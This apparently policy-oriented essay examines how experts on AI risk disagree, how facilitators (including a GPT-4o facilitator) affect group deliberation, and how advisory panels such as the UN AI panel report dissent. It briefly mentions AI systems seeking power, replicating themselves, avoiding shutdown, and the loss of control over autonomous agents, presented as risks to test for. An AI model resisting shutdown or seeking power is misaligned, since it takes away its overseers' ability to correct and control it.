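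Six questions had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group, including ones about American economic growth, whether the United States would require testing before AI systems are deployed, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. These were ten-minute forecasts, and some of the questions failed because of their wording. For instance, both groups cared whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals, but they found two of the questions about this uninformative.

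On a longer-term question, participants forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance and the sceptics' was 2%. The question is a less promising crux than this gap suggests, because even if participants knew the growth rate, they would still disagree about what it implied. This disagreement cut across the groups. Ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI productive enough to cause the boom would also be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control it.

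None of the short-term questions has reached its deadline, so none can yet count as a "no", and most of the expected agreement on METR's question would come from a "no". One forecast from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, but this probably won't settle much about extinction. In the 2023 study, a question about AI solving new mathematical problems had no informational value for the median sceptic.

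### Why the views stayed apart

One reason is that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, since that alone would put her present estimate above 0.1%. In its online summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute adds that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to share a single question that would settle the matter, because if they had one, they would probably already disagree less. Much can also happen between 2030 and 2100, and better questions may exist that nobody in the study thought of.

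The groups were closer on other questions about AI. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. The median concerned participant gave 40%. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

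So the groups disagreed less about whether AI is dangerous than about how soon and how completely it could destroy humanity. The wording of the questions may have shaped this finding. One reader of the institute's summary thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading. The same reader asked whether AI would count as the main force in the world if people only deferred to AI advisers that served them well.

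Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. They believed many things would all have to go wrong for humans to go extinct. The concerned participants thought of species that died out when humans arrived, and believed many things would all have to go right for humans to survive. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. A new fact about AI would not necessarily change either side's starting point.

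The researchers don't know where such differences come from, but mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. The study had 11 people in each group, so the ranking of many cruxes could be due to chance. Nobody has shown that people can forecast their own future beliefs accurately, and in one case thinking for longer reversed the result. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that the risk of existential catastrophe would rise to 37% if AI killed people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second. After about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

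### If nobody changes their mind

The institute brought together thoughtful, paid volunteers for two months, and they finished almost as far apart as they began. That can look like a failure of the method. An article on the project in *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), has "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle.

In academic disputes, by comparison, the opponents usually collect new data together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody reported that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. Each theory often turned out to hold in some circumstances.

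Most of the scholars still thought the joint work was better than their other publications, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances. Isch and colleagues approached 87 people, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the responses come from people whose collaborations went fairly well. These scholars were also judging the quality of their own work. Even so, their reports suggest that serious opponents can produce something useful without either side giving in.

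Someone who has to make a decision needs to know whether the experts' disagreement affects the choice and whether they can get evidence that would help. Whether the experts change each other's minds may be the wrong test. The sceptics and the concerned group in the institute's study had spent weeks talking without much new evidence about AI. If they had converged only because they were tired of arguing, a government would have learned less than it did from their continued disagreement.

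Several sceptics in the study considered their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". If other sceptics agree, the huge gap in estimates might not affect, say, a government's decision whether to pay for independent tests of dangerous capabilities. It could still matter for a costlier measure, such as a long pause in development. If the government wants evidence that would inform both groups, it would do better to fund tests of whether AI systems can replicate themselves and avoid shutdown than to commission another forecast of economic growth.

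Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people in congressional hearings and policy workshops rely on some estimate of the risk but rarely state it. He argues for this kind of work because once the numbers are public, anyone can say whether they are more or less worried than the people who gave them, and why.

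This argument is plausible, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not test whether officials who see a list of cruxes make better decisions than officials who hear an ordinary debate. The list also took more than 900 hours of participants' time alone, over eight weeks, and the release panel has only six weeks until launch.

The study also provides little evidence about disputes between technical and social experts. One group was mostly generalist forecasters and the other mostly AI safety researchers and others who knew the field, and the selection criteria did not require psychologists, lawyers or sociologists. The academics in the other survey mostly argued with people from their own discipline. One difficulty will probably carry over, since the evaluator and the psychologist may distrust each other's kind of evidence as much as the two groups in the study did. They might end up with questions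 like the one about alignment researchers, where a result from a source one side trusts does not persuade the other.

The panel's task is easier in other ways. Its dispute is about the next three months, so evidence can arrive soon enough to use, and the company controls the trial that would supply it. The evaluator and the psychologist could spend an hour agreeing on a definition of dependence and two or three questions for the trial, without generating 250 ideas for cruxes. They could then record what each answer would lead them to recommend. If the evaluator would still choose full release after the worst plausible questionnaire result, the company should find that out before it pays for the trial.

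## What can a facilitator do during the discussion?

A facilitator is a person or program that runs a discussion without deciding its outcome. Good facilitation can get a group to share more of what its members know, but it is much harder to get the group to make better decisions.

A facilitator on the release panel would have six tasks: get the panel to agree on what it is deciding, settle what disputed words mean, draw out what each adviser alone knows, keep criticism on the claim rather than the person, sum up the discussion, and compare the options against all the facts raised. Researchers have run experiments on drawing out facts, summing up and comparing options. Advice on the other three tasks comes mostly from people who run workshops, and they have rarely tested whether it works better than an ordinary discussion.

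### Agreeing on the question and the words

The evaluator is mainly judging the chatbot's replies and the lawyer the company's promises, and the panel could easily miss the difference. The facilitator therefore starts by writing down the decision the panel will advise on: within six weeks, the company will choose full release, restricted release or holding back. She also asks how many users a restricted release would allow, because if one adviser imagines a thousand and another a million, they are discussing different options.

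A general team-building workshop may not be enough for this. In one evaluation of such a workshop for interdisciplinary research teams, attendees scored higher than non-attendees on trust and readiness to collaborate, but they were no clearer about their team's goals or how the team would work.

Disputed words also need attention early. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, recommend glossaries of key terms for meetings between American and Chinese experts, and suggest that writing one together may help people cooperate. But a glossary can't settle every argument about a word. At the Stanford workshop for safety and ethics researchers, speakers disagreed about "alignment", which usually means that an AI system's behaviour is compatible with human interests. Valenzuela and Harding report that Shiri Dori-Hacohen objected to the idea that there is a single set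 of human desires to align a system with. Mark Riedl proposed aligning systems with the norms of the community that uses them, and the audience asked who in the community would decide what those norms were. A facilitator who treated this as confusion over terms would have missed that they were arguing about whose wishes should count.

People from different disciplines may also disagree about what good research is without having said so. The Toolbox dialogue method tries to bring these disagreements into the open. According to slides from i2Insights (2013), it grew out of a 2005 seminar at the University of Idaho, after graduate students on a team research project had asked for help. Participants mark how much they agree with each of a list of statements about research, discuss the statements, and may then mark them again. Pohl (2020), in *Toolbox dialogue approach*, describes the aim as making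 researchers aware of their own discipline's style of thinking and of their collaborators'. The facilitator mostly stays out of the conversation, because the people who run these workshops find that teams take the discussion more seriously when they work out their own views.

On the release panel, one statement might be "A harm is established only when someone has measured how often it happens." The evaluator might agree strongly and the psychologist disagree strongly, while the lawyer says a court might care more about whether the company knew of the risk. Before anyone criticises anyone else's data, they would then know that they disagree about what it takes to establish a harm.

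The panel would have to write its own statements. td-net, a Swiss network for research across disciplines, says the original ones deal with issues familiar to researchers and advises against using them with other participants. To tailor the themes to a team, MICHR's *Toolbox Dialogue Workshop*, a service for researchers at the University of Michigan, needs at least four weeks' notice, though the workshop itself lasts only one to three hours. That much notice would use up most of the six weeks before the chatbot's launch.

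Evaluations of the method are encouraging but don't show that it improves decisions. The slides cite 139 participants' ratings of the workshops. *Enhancing cross-disciplinary science through philosophical dialogue* draws on 20 workshops with teams of scientists and reports better "group metacognition", roughly a team's awareness of how its members think. In a course for 17 students, mostly in nursing, all three measures of the students' progress improved. *Toolbox Sessions*, from TDI, the group that runs the workshops, also mentions an outside evaluation in 2017. Participants' ratings can show that they found a conversation worthwhile, but not that it helped them more than an ordinary conversation of the same length would have.

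Other training for research teams has a similar problem. *What Team Science leaders really want* describes a search that found five methods, all of which were already spreading while the searchers were still exploring whether they worked.

### Drawing out what each adviser alone knows

Many groups begin by asking everyone what they would choose, which is probably a mistake. In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) analysed recordings of 17 student groups working on a hidden profile, and 14 of them began this way. They also cite an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when they had to exchange facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first. This is some of the best evidence that a simple instruction can improve a group's choice. If the advisers have already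 written down private estimates, the facilitator can keep them to herself until the group has shared its facts.

Members may also hide that they are hearing something for the first time. Nobody had told the students that their information sheets differed, and some went along with facts they couldn't find on their own sheets. One eventually admitted it, in the words used as the paper's title. A facilitator can prevent some of this embarrassment by saying at the start that everyone has seen different evidence. She can also say who has seen what. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum in which groups shared more information and made better decisions when it was clearer which members knew what. The release panel's facilitator might introduce the engineer as the person who tested the age check and ask him what he found.

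The largest recent test of facilitation used a hidden profile. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups of five, each of which had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. With one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the facts each member received put Myloria ahead, with 3 points against 1 or 2 for the others. The groups had ten minutes to discuss the choice in a text chat.

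The experimenters assigned each group at random to one of four conditions. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder that people might have different information and should share it. Others had a human facilitator, a sixth participant who knew nothing about the cities. The rest had an AI facilitator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which sent a message about every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Both kinds of facilitator had the same basic instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons.

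On average, groups with the AI facilitator raised 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, and 1.6 more than groups that saw the reminder. The reminder and the human facilitators made no clear difference compared with no help.

The AI seems to have worked mainly by calling on people who had said little. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, almost a quarter of whom never singled anyone out. The least active members raised more facts with the AI's help, while the most active members did not. Overall, the groups raised more facts without writing more messages.

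| Help for the group | Groups | Every member raised a fact | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by scoring the facts raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| Reminder | 71 | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 70 | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 70 | 61% | 23% | 63% |

None of this improved the final choice. The four success rates are close enough that chance could explain the differences. Alsobay and colleagues chose the number of groups to detect a change in the facts raised, so they could have missed a modest effect on decisions. Compared with no help, the AI's effect on the success rate has a rough 95% interval from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely in this setting.

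The extra facts may not have been the ones the groups needed. If groups had simply scored the facts they raised, 63% of those with the AI would have chosen the best city, only slightly more than the 60% of those with no help. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that sharing more facts may also have left groups less time to think about them. Groups also gave Myloria's points too much weight. In choices between Myloria and Eldoron, a one-point change in Myloria's score affected the decision nearly twice as much as the same change in Eldoron's. This fits the finding by Faulmüller and colleagues that people stick with a first preference even after seeing all the facts.

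The experiment is weak evidence about trained facilitators, because its human facilitators were ordinary participants with a page of instructions. An experienced professional might have noticed that a group was clinging to Myloria. Professionals in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. The AI facilitator, GPT-4o, is also well behind today's best models. Participants rated it better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, and a better model could write shorter ones, which might make it less distracting.

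The finding about quiet members probably applies to expert panels better than the other findings do. The facilitator of the release panel can ask each adviser by name for a fact nobody has mentioned yet. This takes little effort, and it matters more when one person's knowledge could change the decision. But an engineer who is silent because he fears for his job may not respond as an inattentive online participant would.

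### Keeping criticism on the claim

A facilitator can restate a personal criticism as a factual claim, so that the person criticized can address the claim rather than retaliate. If the evaluator tells the psychologist, "You only ever see the worst cases," the facilitator can rephrase this as a claim that the psychologist's patients are not typical of the chatbot's users, and ask both of them how the company could find out.

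Guest and colleagues similarly advise facilitators of international AI safety meetings to ask open questions, restate a participant's view before responding to it, and point out when people are talking past each other. If the group is deadlocked, they suggest splitting it into smaller working groups. They also recommend the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

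Guest and colleagues drew these practices from handbooks on unofficial diplomacy, three sets of past meetings and their own experience of safety dialogues, which they acknowledge was limited. They did not test the practices. One set of meetings was the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms control. Historians of Pugwash credit its cooperative atmosphere with helping somewhat, but nobody knows how the same scientists would have got on without it.

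Some of their advice would suit the release panel badly. It was meant for meetings of mostly technical people from rival countries, and it suggests that participants set aside broader disagreements, such as those over US-China relations, to work on risks they share. The release panel can't set aside its disagreement about whether lonely adults should be free to take a risk, because this is part of the decision. Guest and colleagues also want facilitators to highlight agreement before exploring disagreement. That may calm a hostile meeting, but a panel that agreed in the first ten minutes needs to explore disagreement first. Guest and colleagues also acknowledge that confidentiality makes it harder to hold people accountable for what they said.

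Participants also need to trust the facilitator. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics considered biased towards communism. The outside advisers could be similarly suspicious of a facilitator paid by the chatbot company. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to be open about their motives from the start, because participants who discover those motives later may feel misled.

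The format of a meeting can make it easier to discuss a claim on its merits. The Stanford workshop followed talks with audience discussion, and Valenzuela and Harding's account gives many examples of objections that stayed on the subject. *Interdisciplinary workshop in the philosophy of medicine* describes a format that brings the disciplines into closer contact. A health professional introduced each topic and a philosopher then commented on it, so everyone heard two points of view before the general discussion. The organisers limited the number of participants, rotated the chair and gave more time to discussion than to speakers. On the release panel, the psychologist could comment first on the evaluator's tests, and the evaluator could comment first on the psychologist's cases. Neither workshop compared its format with another, so these ideas are worth trying but unproven.

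### Recapitulating

A good summary relates the speakers' views to each other and to the decision, rather than just listing them. The release panel's facilitator might say that the evaluator's tests and the psychologist's cases could both be right if dependence grows slowly, and then ask what this means for a restricted release with a review after three months. If she has misunderstood someone, that person can correct her before the panel builds on the mistake.

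An experiment at a German university tested recapitulation on a question that, like many in AI governance, has no right answer. Groups of four students had to write a joint statement on whether people should have to work for the state in return for welfare benefits. In 12 groups all the members agreed beforehand, and in 24 they did not. Half of the divided groups discussed the question freely for 25 minutes. In the other half, two members who agreed with each other talked for seven minutes and summed up their discussion. A third member with a different opinion then joined them, and the fourth joined after another seven minutes and another summary.

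The researchers scored each statement from 1 to 7 for how well it dealt with different points of view. A statement scored 1 if it gave only one side, 3 if it recognised several, and 5 if it also worked out how they were related, for example by describing a trade-off. Groups that agreed from the start averaged about 2.3, divided groups 3.0, and divided groups that recapitulated about 3.8. In eight of the 12 groups that recapitulated, the joint statement scored higher than anything a member had written alone beforehand, compared with two of the 12 groups in each of the other conditions.

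The results fit the idea that disagreement brings out different views and recapitulation helps people connect them. But with so few groups, the average difference between divided groups that recapitulated and those that didn't could be due to chance. Members of the recapitulating groups also joined one at a time, so the late arrivals' opinions may explain part of the difference. A statement can also describe a trade-off well and still recommend the wrong side. Finally, the groups that recapitulated did no better than the best of four people working alone. A company might not need the meeting if it knew in advance which adviser would write the best analysis, but it usually doesn't.

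### Comparing the options against all the facts

Many of the groups choosing a host city would have done better by simply adding up the facts they had raised. The obvious remedy is to make groups do this.

Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, tried something similar with 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who make group decisions for a living. Working in groups of three, they had to choose the best of three candidates for a management job, in a hidden profile adapted from the pilot experiment. About half of the groups used one of two procedures. In one, each member drew a card with a candidate's letter and led the discussion of that candidate's strengths and weaknesses. In the other, the group filled in a table, marking each candidate as good or bad on each of ten competencies.

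Of the groups that reached a decision, three of 21 with a procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of 21 without one. These numbers are too small to show that the procedures did harm, since they are compatible with anything from a loss of about 33 percentage points to a gain of about 14. Only eight groups received the table, and they had to fill it in from memory. The comparison was also not fully random, because the meeting people attended determined whether they used a procedure.

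Still, the board members did not do noticeably better than students usually do on such problems. When at least two members of a group favoured the same candidate beforehand, the group chose that candidate 83% of the time. All seven groups that started with three different favourites chose wrongly, whereas half of such groups in the professorship experiment chose correctly. Seven groups are too few to overturn that result, but they are a reason not to rely on it.

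The procedures did make the board members feel more thorough. Groups that used one spent about two and a half minutes longer on the decision and rated themselves higher on weighing the pros and cons. Across all the groups, neither confidence in the decision nor satisfaction with the process was related to whether the group chose well. A company may sincerely believe that a completed table proves it deliberated carefully.

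A table is still useful for checking that nobody has forgotten a fact. On the release panel, the facilitator could list every fact raised and ask what it implies for each of the three options, including holding back. Each adviser should then weight the rows separately rather than add up the marks, so that the panel can see whether advisers disagree about the facts or about what matters.

Nicholson and colleagues had more success by asking groups to imagine that their choice had failed. Their exercise resembles the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and works out why. In their main experiment, 59 student groups had first chosen the wrong candidate for a job. Of these, 33 imagined that the person they hired had done badly over the following year, then listed reasons and possible remedies, while the other 26 did an unrelated word task. Ten of the groups that imagined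 failure then switched to the best candidate, and none of the others did.

That comparison left out the groups that had been right from the start. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, which had no comparison group, suggests why this matters. After the exercise, 11 of the 25 groups that had first chosen a wrong candidate switched to the best one, but 18 of the 31 that had first chosen the best one switched away. The number of groups with the right answer fell from 31 to 24. Imagining failure may make people doubt whatever they have chosen. The release panel would do better to imagine the failure of every option. Full release might fail because of dependence that short tests missed, and holding back might fail because lonely users turned to a rival's less careful product.

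Nicholson and colleagues also cite two simpler techniques. Groups made better decisions when they had to rank all the options instead of only naming a favourite. In another study, some groups made an "if-then" plan to review the advantages of the options they did not favour before deciding, and they outperformed groups that only resolved to do so. A facilitator could get the release panel to agree that if it is about to vote, it will first review the case for each option it is about to reject. The groups in these studies had a best answer to find, as in the other experiments on hidden profiles, and nobody has shown that these techniques help experts whose values differ.

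### An AI that looks for common ground

The best-known AI system for group deliberation, the "Habermas Machine", works through written statements rather than by facilitating a chat. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a social or political question. A language model drafts a statement that the group might share, members criticise it, and the model revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those that human mediators wrote, and many moved closer to a shared view.

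This is useful if a group wants a statement that most of its members can accept, but it is less clearly useful for expert advice. All four members of the release panel might endorse a statement that the company should introduce the chatbot carefully and protect vulnerable users. The company would still not know which option to choose, and the statement might leave out the gap in the age check. The machine's successful statements did take account of minority views as well as the majority's, but participants' approval of a statement can't show whether it includes the most important fact.

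Participants at the Stanford workshop had a similar worry about another project. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model, then kept the rules that had enough consensus. According to Valenzuela and Harding, participants asked whether this favoured the majority's views, and whether it would be better to write several sets of rules when people disagree.

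In the newer experiment on host cities, the AI took part in the discussion live and was not instructed to seek agreement. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that such systems could complement the Habermas Machine by steering discussions towards consensus in real time. For an expert panel, steering towards the objections may be more helpful. If the release panel used the Habermas Machine, the company would probably learn more from the advisers' criticisms of the draft than from the statement they accepted.

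## How should expert advice report dissent?

If experts still disagree after discussion, and the disagreement could change the decision, their advice should state the disputed claim and each side's reasons. A single agreed text is easier to use and works well for facts that nobody on the panel disputes, but it can mislead when the panel words it so that members who disagree can all sign it.

### Three ways to write the same advice

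Suppose the release panel has run out of time. The engineer and the lawyer want a restricted release, the evaluator wants a full one, and the psychologist wants to hold the chatbot back. If the panel wrote a single agreed text, it would recommend a restricted release with a review after three months. The company would have a clear answer, but it wouldn't learn that two of its four advisers had wanted something else.

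The panel could instead add two signed dissents to the same recommendation. The evaluator would write that the psychologist's patients may not resemble ordinary users. The psychologist would write that dependence takes months to form, so a review after three months may miss many cases. The company could act on the psychologist's dissent, for example by adding a second review, without accepting her overall view.

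The third form presents options that each depend on stated assumptions, rather than a single recommendation. The figures below are the evaluator's and the psychologist's earlier estimates of how many users would become dependent within three months.

| | Adults' freedom comes first | Protecting lonely users comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 in 1,000 users become dependent | Full release | Restricted release |
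| 55 in 1,000 users become dependent | Restricted release | Hold back |

A trial could show which row the company is in, but the company has to choose the column. The table makes it harder to present that choice as a scientific finding.

The table also shows that two advisers could both sign a recommendation for restricted release while disagreeing about the facts and the values. One expects little dependence but puts protection first, and the other expects a lot but puts freedom first. If the trial found 55 dependent users per 1,000, the first would withdraw the chatbot and the second would keep it on sale.

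When a panel lists options, a company can pick whichever assumptions justify what it already wanted to do. The panel can make this harder by saying how likely it considers each row and asking the company to publish the assumptions it relied on.

### Shared uncertainty and disagreement

A panel that writes "30 in 1,000, give or take 25" could mean two different things. Perhaps all four advisers have a best guess of 30 and are each unsure by about 25. Or perhaps two are certain the answer is 5 and the other two are certain it is 55. If the panel gives each adviser equal weight, the overall spread has two parts:

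total variance = average of the advisers' own variances + variance of their best guesses

The variance is 625 + 0 for the first panel and 0 + 625 for the second. Both panels therefore have a standard deviation of 25, and the published sentence is the same.

The company should get the first panel more data and have the second start by finding out why its members are so sure of different numbers. Most real panels, like the Forecasting Research Institute's, have some of each problem. An advisory report should therefore give the individual estimates, or at least the two parts of the spread, as well as the combined range.

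### The argument over climate assessments

Climate scientists debated how to report dissent long before AI panels existed. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC thought the published research gave no basis for estimating it.

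Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, accepted that consensus had helped establish the basic facts of climate change. But they objected that pursuing agreement can lead a panel to set aside what its models handle badly, which may include the most damaging outcomes. They wanted assessments to pay more attention to such outcomes and draw on other evidence, including expert elicitation. The IPCC had disclosed the omission, but an engineer planning a sea wall could easily remember the 59-centimetre figure without the caveat.

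Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, went further in *Keep it complex* (2010). He argued that officials press experts for one definitive answer even when the evidence supports several, and that advice should be "plural and conditional". He meant that experts should present each reasonable interpretation with the assumptions and values it depends on. They can still reject an interpretation that contradicts the evidence. The table for the release panel is a small example of such advice.

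In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore ask when outsiders should trust a group's conclusion. They argue that trust should depend on the quality of the deliberation rather than on unanimity, because a group that has to be unanimous has a reason to hide its doubts. Deliberation is better when there is a minority that the others have to take seriously. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which members let a conclusion stand as the group's position even if some of them don't believe it, and the group reports accurately who agrees and who does not. A dissenter who says that her colleagues heard her out and answered her properly may reassure an outsider more than her agreement would.

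The three papers offer arguments, and none tests whether governments decide better with one form of advice than another. Still, Beatty and Moore's worry about unanimity fits the finding that groups leave many facts unmentioned when all their members start with the same preference.

### The United Nations panel

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Under its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution has no rule on how members should reach conclusions or handle disagreement.

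Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague text because they couldn't agree on a fuller set of principles. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, by contrast, each have an assembly of member states that sets the rules for writing and approving reports.

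The United Nations' AI panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". The resolution doesn't include that duty, so the panel seems to have set itself a higher standard than governments did.

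The report opens with a disclaimer that it represents a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). The wording is nearly the same as in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of an earlier United Nations advisory body, which called its agreement a "majority consensus".

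Members have let a text stand without each endorsing all of it, which is half of what Beatty and Moore recommend. But readers can't tell which points some members rejected, because no finding comes with a named dissent or a count of the members who supported it.

### Did the panel smooth over dissent?

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* a week after the panel's report came out. They accused the panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". They argue that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions can be expected to disagree, and that the value of such a panel lies in making their disagreement visible.

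The charge is weakest on economics. The panel reports that forecasts differ by an order of magnitude. At the low end, AI raises total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from the same labour and capital) by less than 1% over ten years. Intermediate forecasts put gross domestic product 5% to 7% higher after a decade. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. These forecasts measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, but the panel also explains that they diverge because forecasters make different assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks.

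A footnote cites a recent survey of economists and other forecasters. Most of their disagreement remained when they assumed the same rate of AI progress. The panel concludes that the respondents disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI. This finding is close to the advice Stirling wanted, and a finance ministry can use it because it implies that better forecasts of AI capabilities would leave most of the economic dispute unresolved.

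The panel settles a conflict about jobs too quickly. One study found a relative fall of about 15% in the employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel presents the contrast as evidence that AI has different effects under different institutions. Institutions may explain the contrast, but so could differences in what the researchers measured, since the American result concerns a narrow age group. Later in the report, the panel concedes that research doesn't yet allow a clear conclusion about labour markets.

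The charge is strongest on the future of AI. The panel writes that the field is advancing "ultimately" towards self-improving systems and that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows significantly as they gain autonomy. It mentions that some forecasters expect AI-written code to speed up progress, but it doesn't set out the opposing view. Loss of control is also missing from its list of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, although the list gives only examples. Yet the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues found that experts differ sharply on catastrophic risk.

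Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, later drew a distinction that would have helped in those passages. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, he separates what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. If the panel marked each claim about the future as known or extrapolated, governments could see where experts disagree without reading 40 opinions.

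Tucker and colleagues also object that the report covers existing harms much less thoroughly than frontier AI and catastrophic risk. This is debatable, since the report has whole sections on neglected languages, human rights and child safety. Their related objection about method is harder to answer, because the panel doesn't explain how it chose and ranked its topics. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

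They propose that the panel publish what counts as consensus, how it handles minority positions, and the competing views on contested questions with the evidence for each. These improvements would be easy to make. They also want records of the panel's deliberations, which is riskier. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and they might speak less freely if their employers could read the minutes. A dissenter who writes a signed note at the end, by contrast, can decide what to make public. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested something similar, with an advisory council that could add dissenting opinions as footnotes to the annual report.

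Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, was a member of the 2024 advisory body that used nearly the same disclaimer, a fact she and her co-authors disclose. But that body was giving policy advice, and the new panel says its job is to document disagreement, so she can expect more of the new panel without contradicting herself.

### The case for a common text

Governments that employ few AI specialists have the most to gain from one agreed text. The panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance, and adds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A ministry with no AI staff would struggle to judge between two specialists who disagree about whether a safety test is valid. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said he was looking to the panel for "an authoritative reference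 point" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). According to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs called the report a common baseline for governments everywhere.

A common text also makes it harder for each delegation to quote only the expert it agrees with. If every finding came with a dissent, governments could spend a conference arguing about which experts to believe.

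Governments need enough agreement to support a particular commitment, which may be much less than agreement on the science. As one sceptic in the study of extinction risk argued, people who estimate a risk very differently can still want the same policy. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) therefore seems to go too far in calling global technical consensus "a necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment on protecting people from AI harms.

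These arguments support a common text, but the panel can still include dissents. A ministry with no specialists can read only the agreed summary, while one about to write a licensing law can also read the disputed points. A short list of disagreements that could change a decision would probably serve both better than a long appendix of minor objections.

Tucker and colleagues also suggest that governments might filter the panel's reports, as they can with the IPCC's summary for policymakers, which they approve line by line. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. That protects the members from one source of pressure, but it doesn't show how they settled their differences.

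### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began earlier, after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and started with clearer rules on dissent. Bengio has chaired it from the start. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure for the first two editions, published in May 2024 (interim) and January 2025 (full).

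Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts written by a separate group. The Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the advisers to consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. He also has the final say on wording. The advisers then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This arrangement lets one person write a clear sentence where a committee might have settled for a vague one. Advisers can check that power by objecting in a footnote. This right is useful even when nobody exercises it, because an adviser who chose not to object was presumably willing to accept the text. Readers can infer less from a UN panel member's silence, since the panel has announced no such option. Some advisers, however, work for the governments that nominated them and may hesitate to publish an objection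 that others would read as their country's position.

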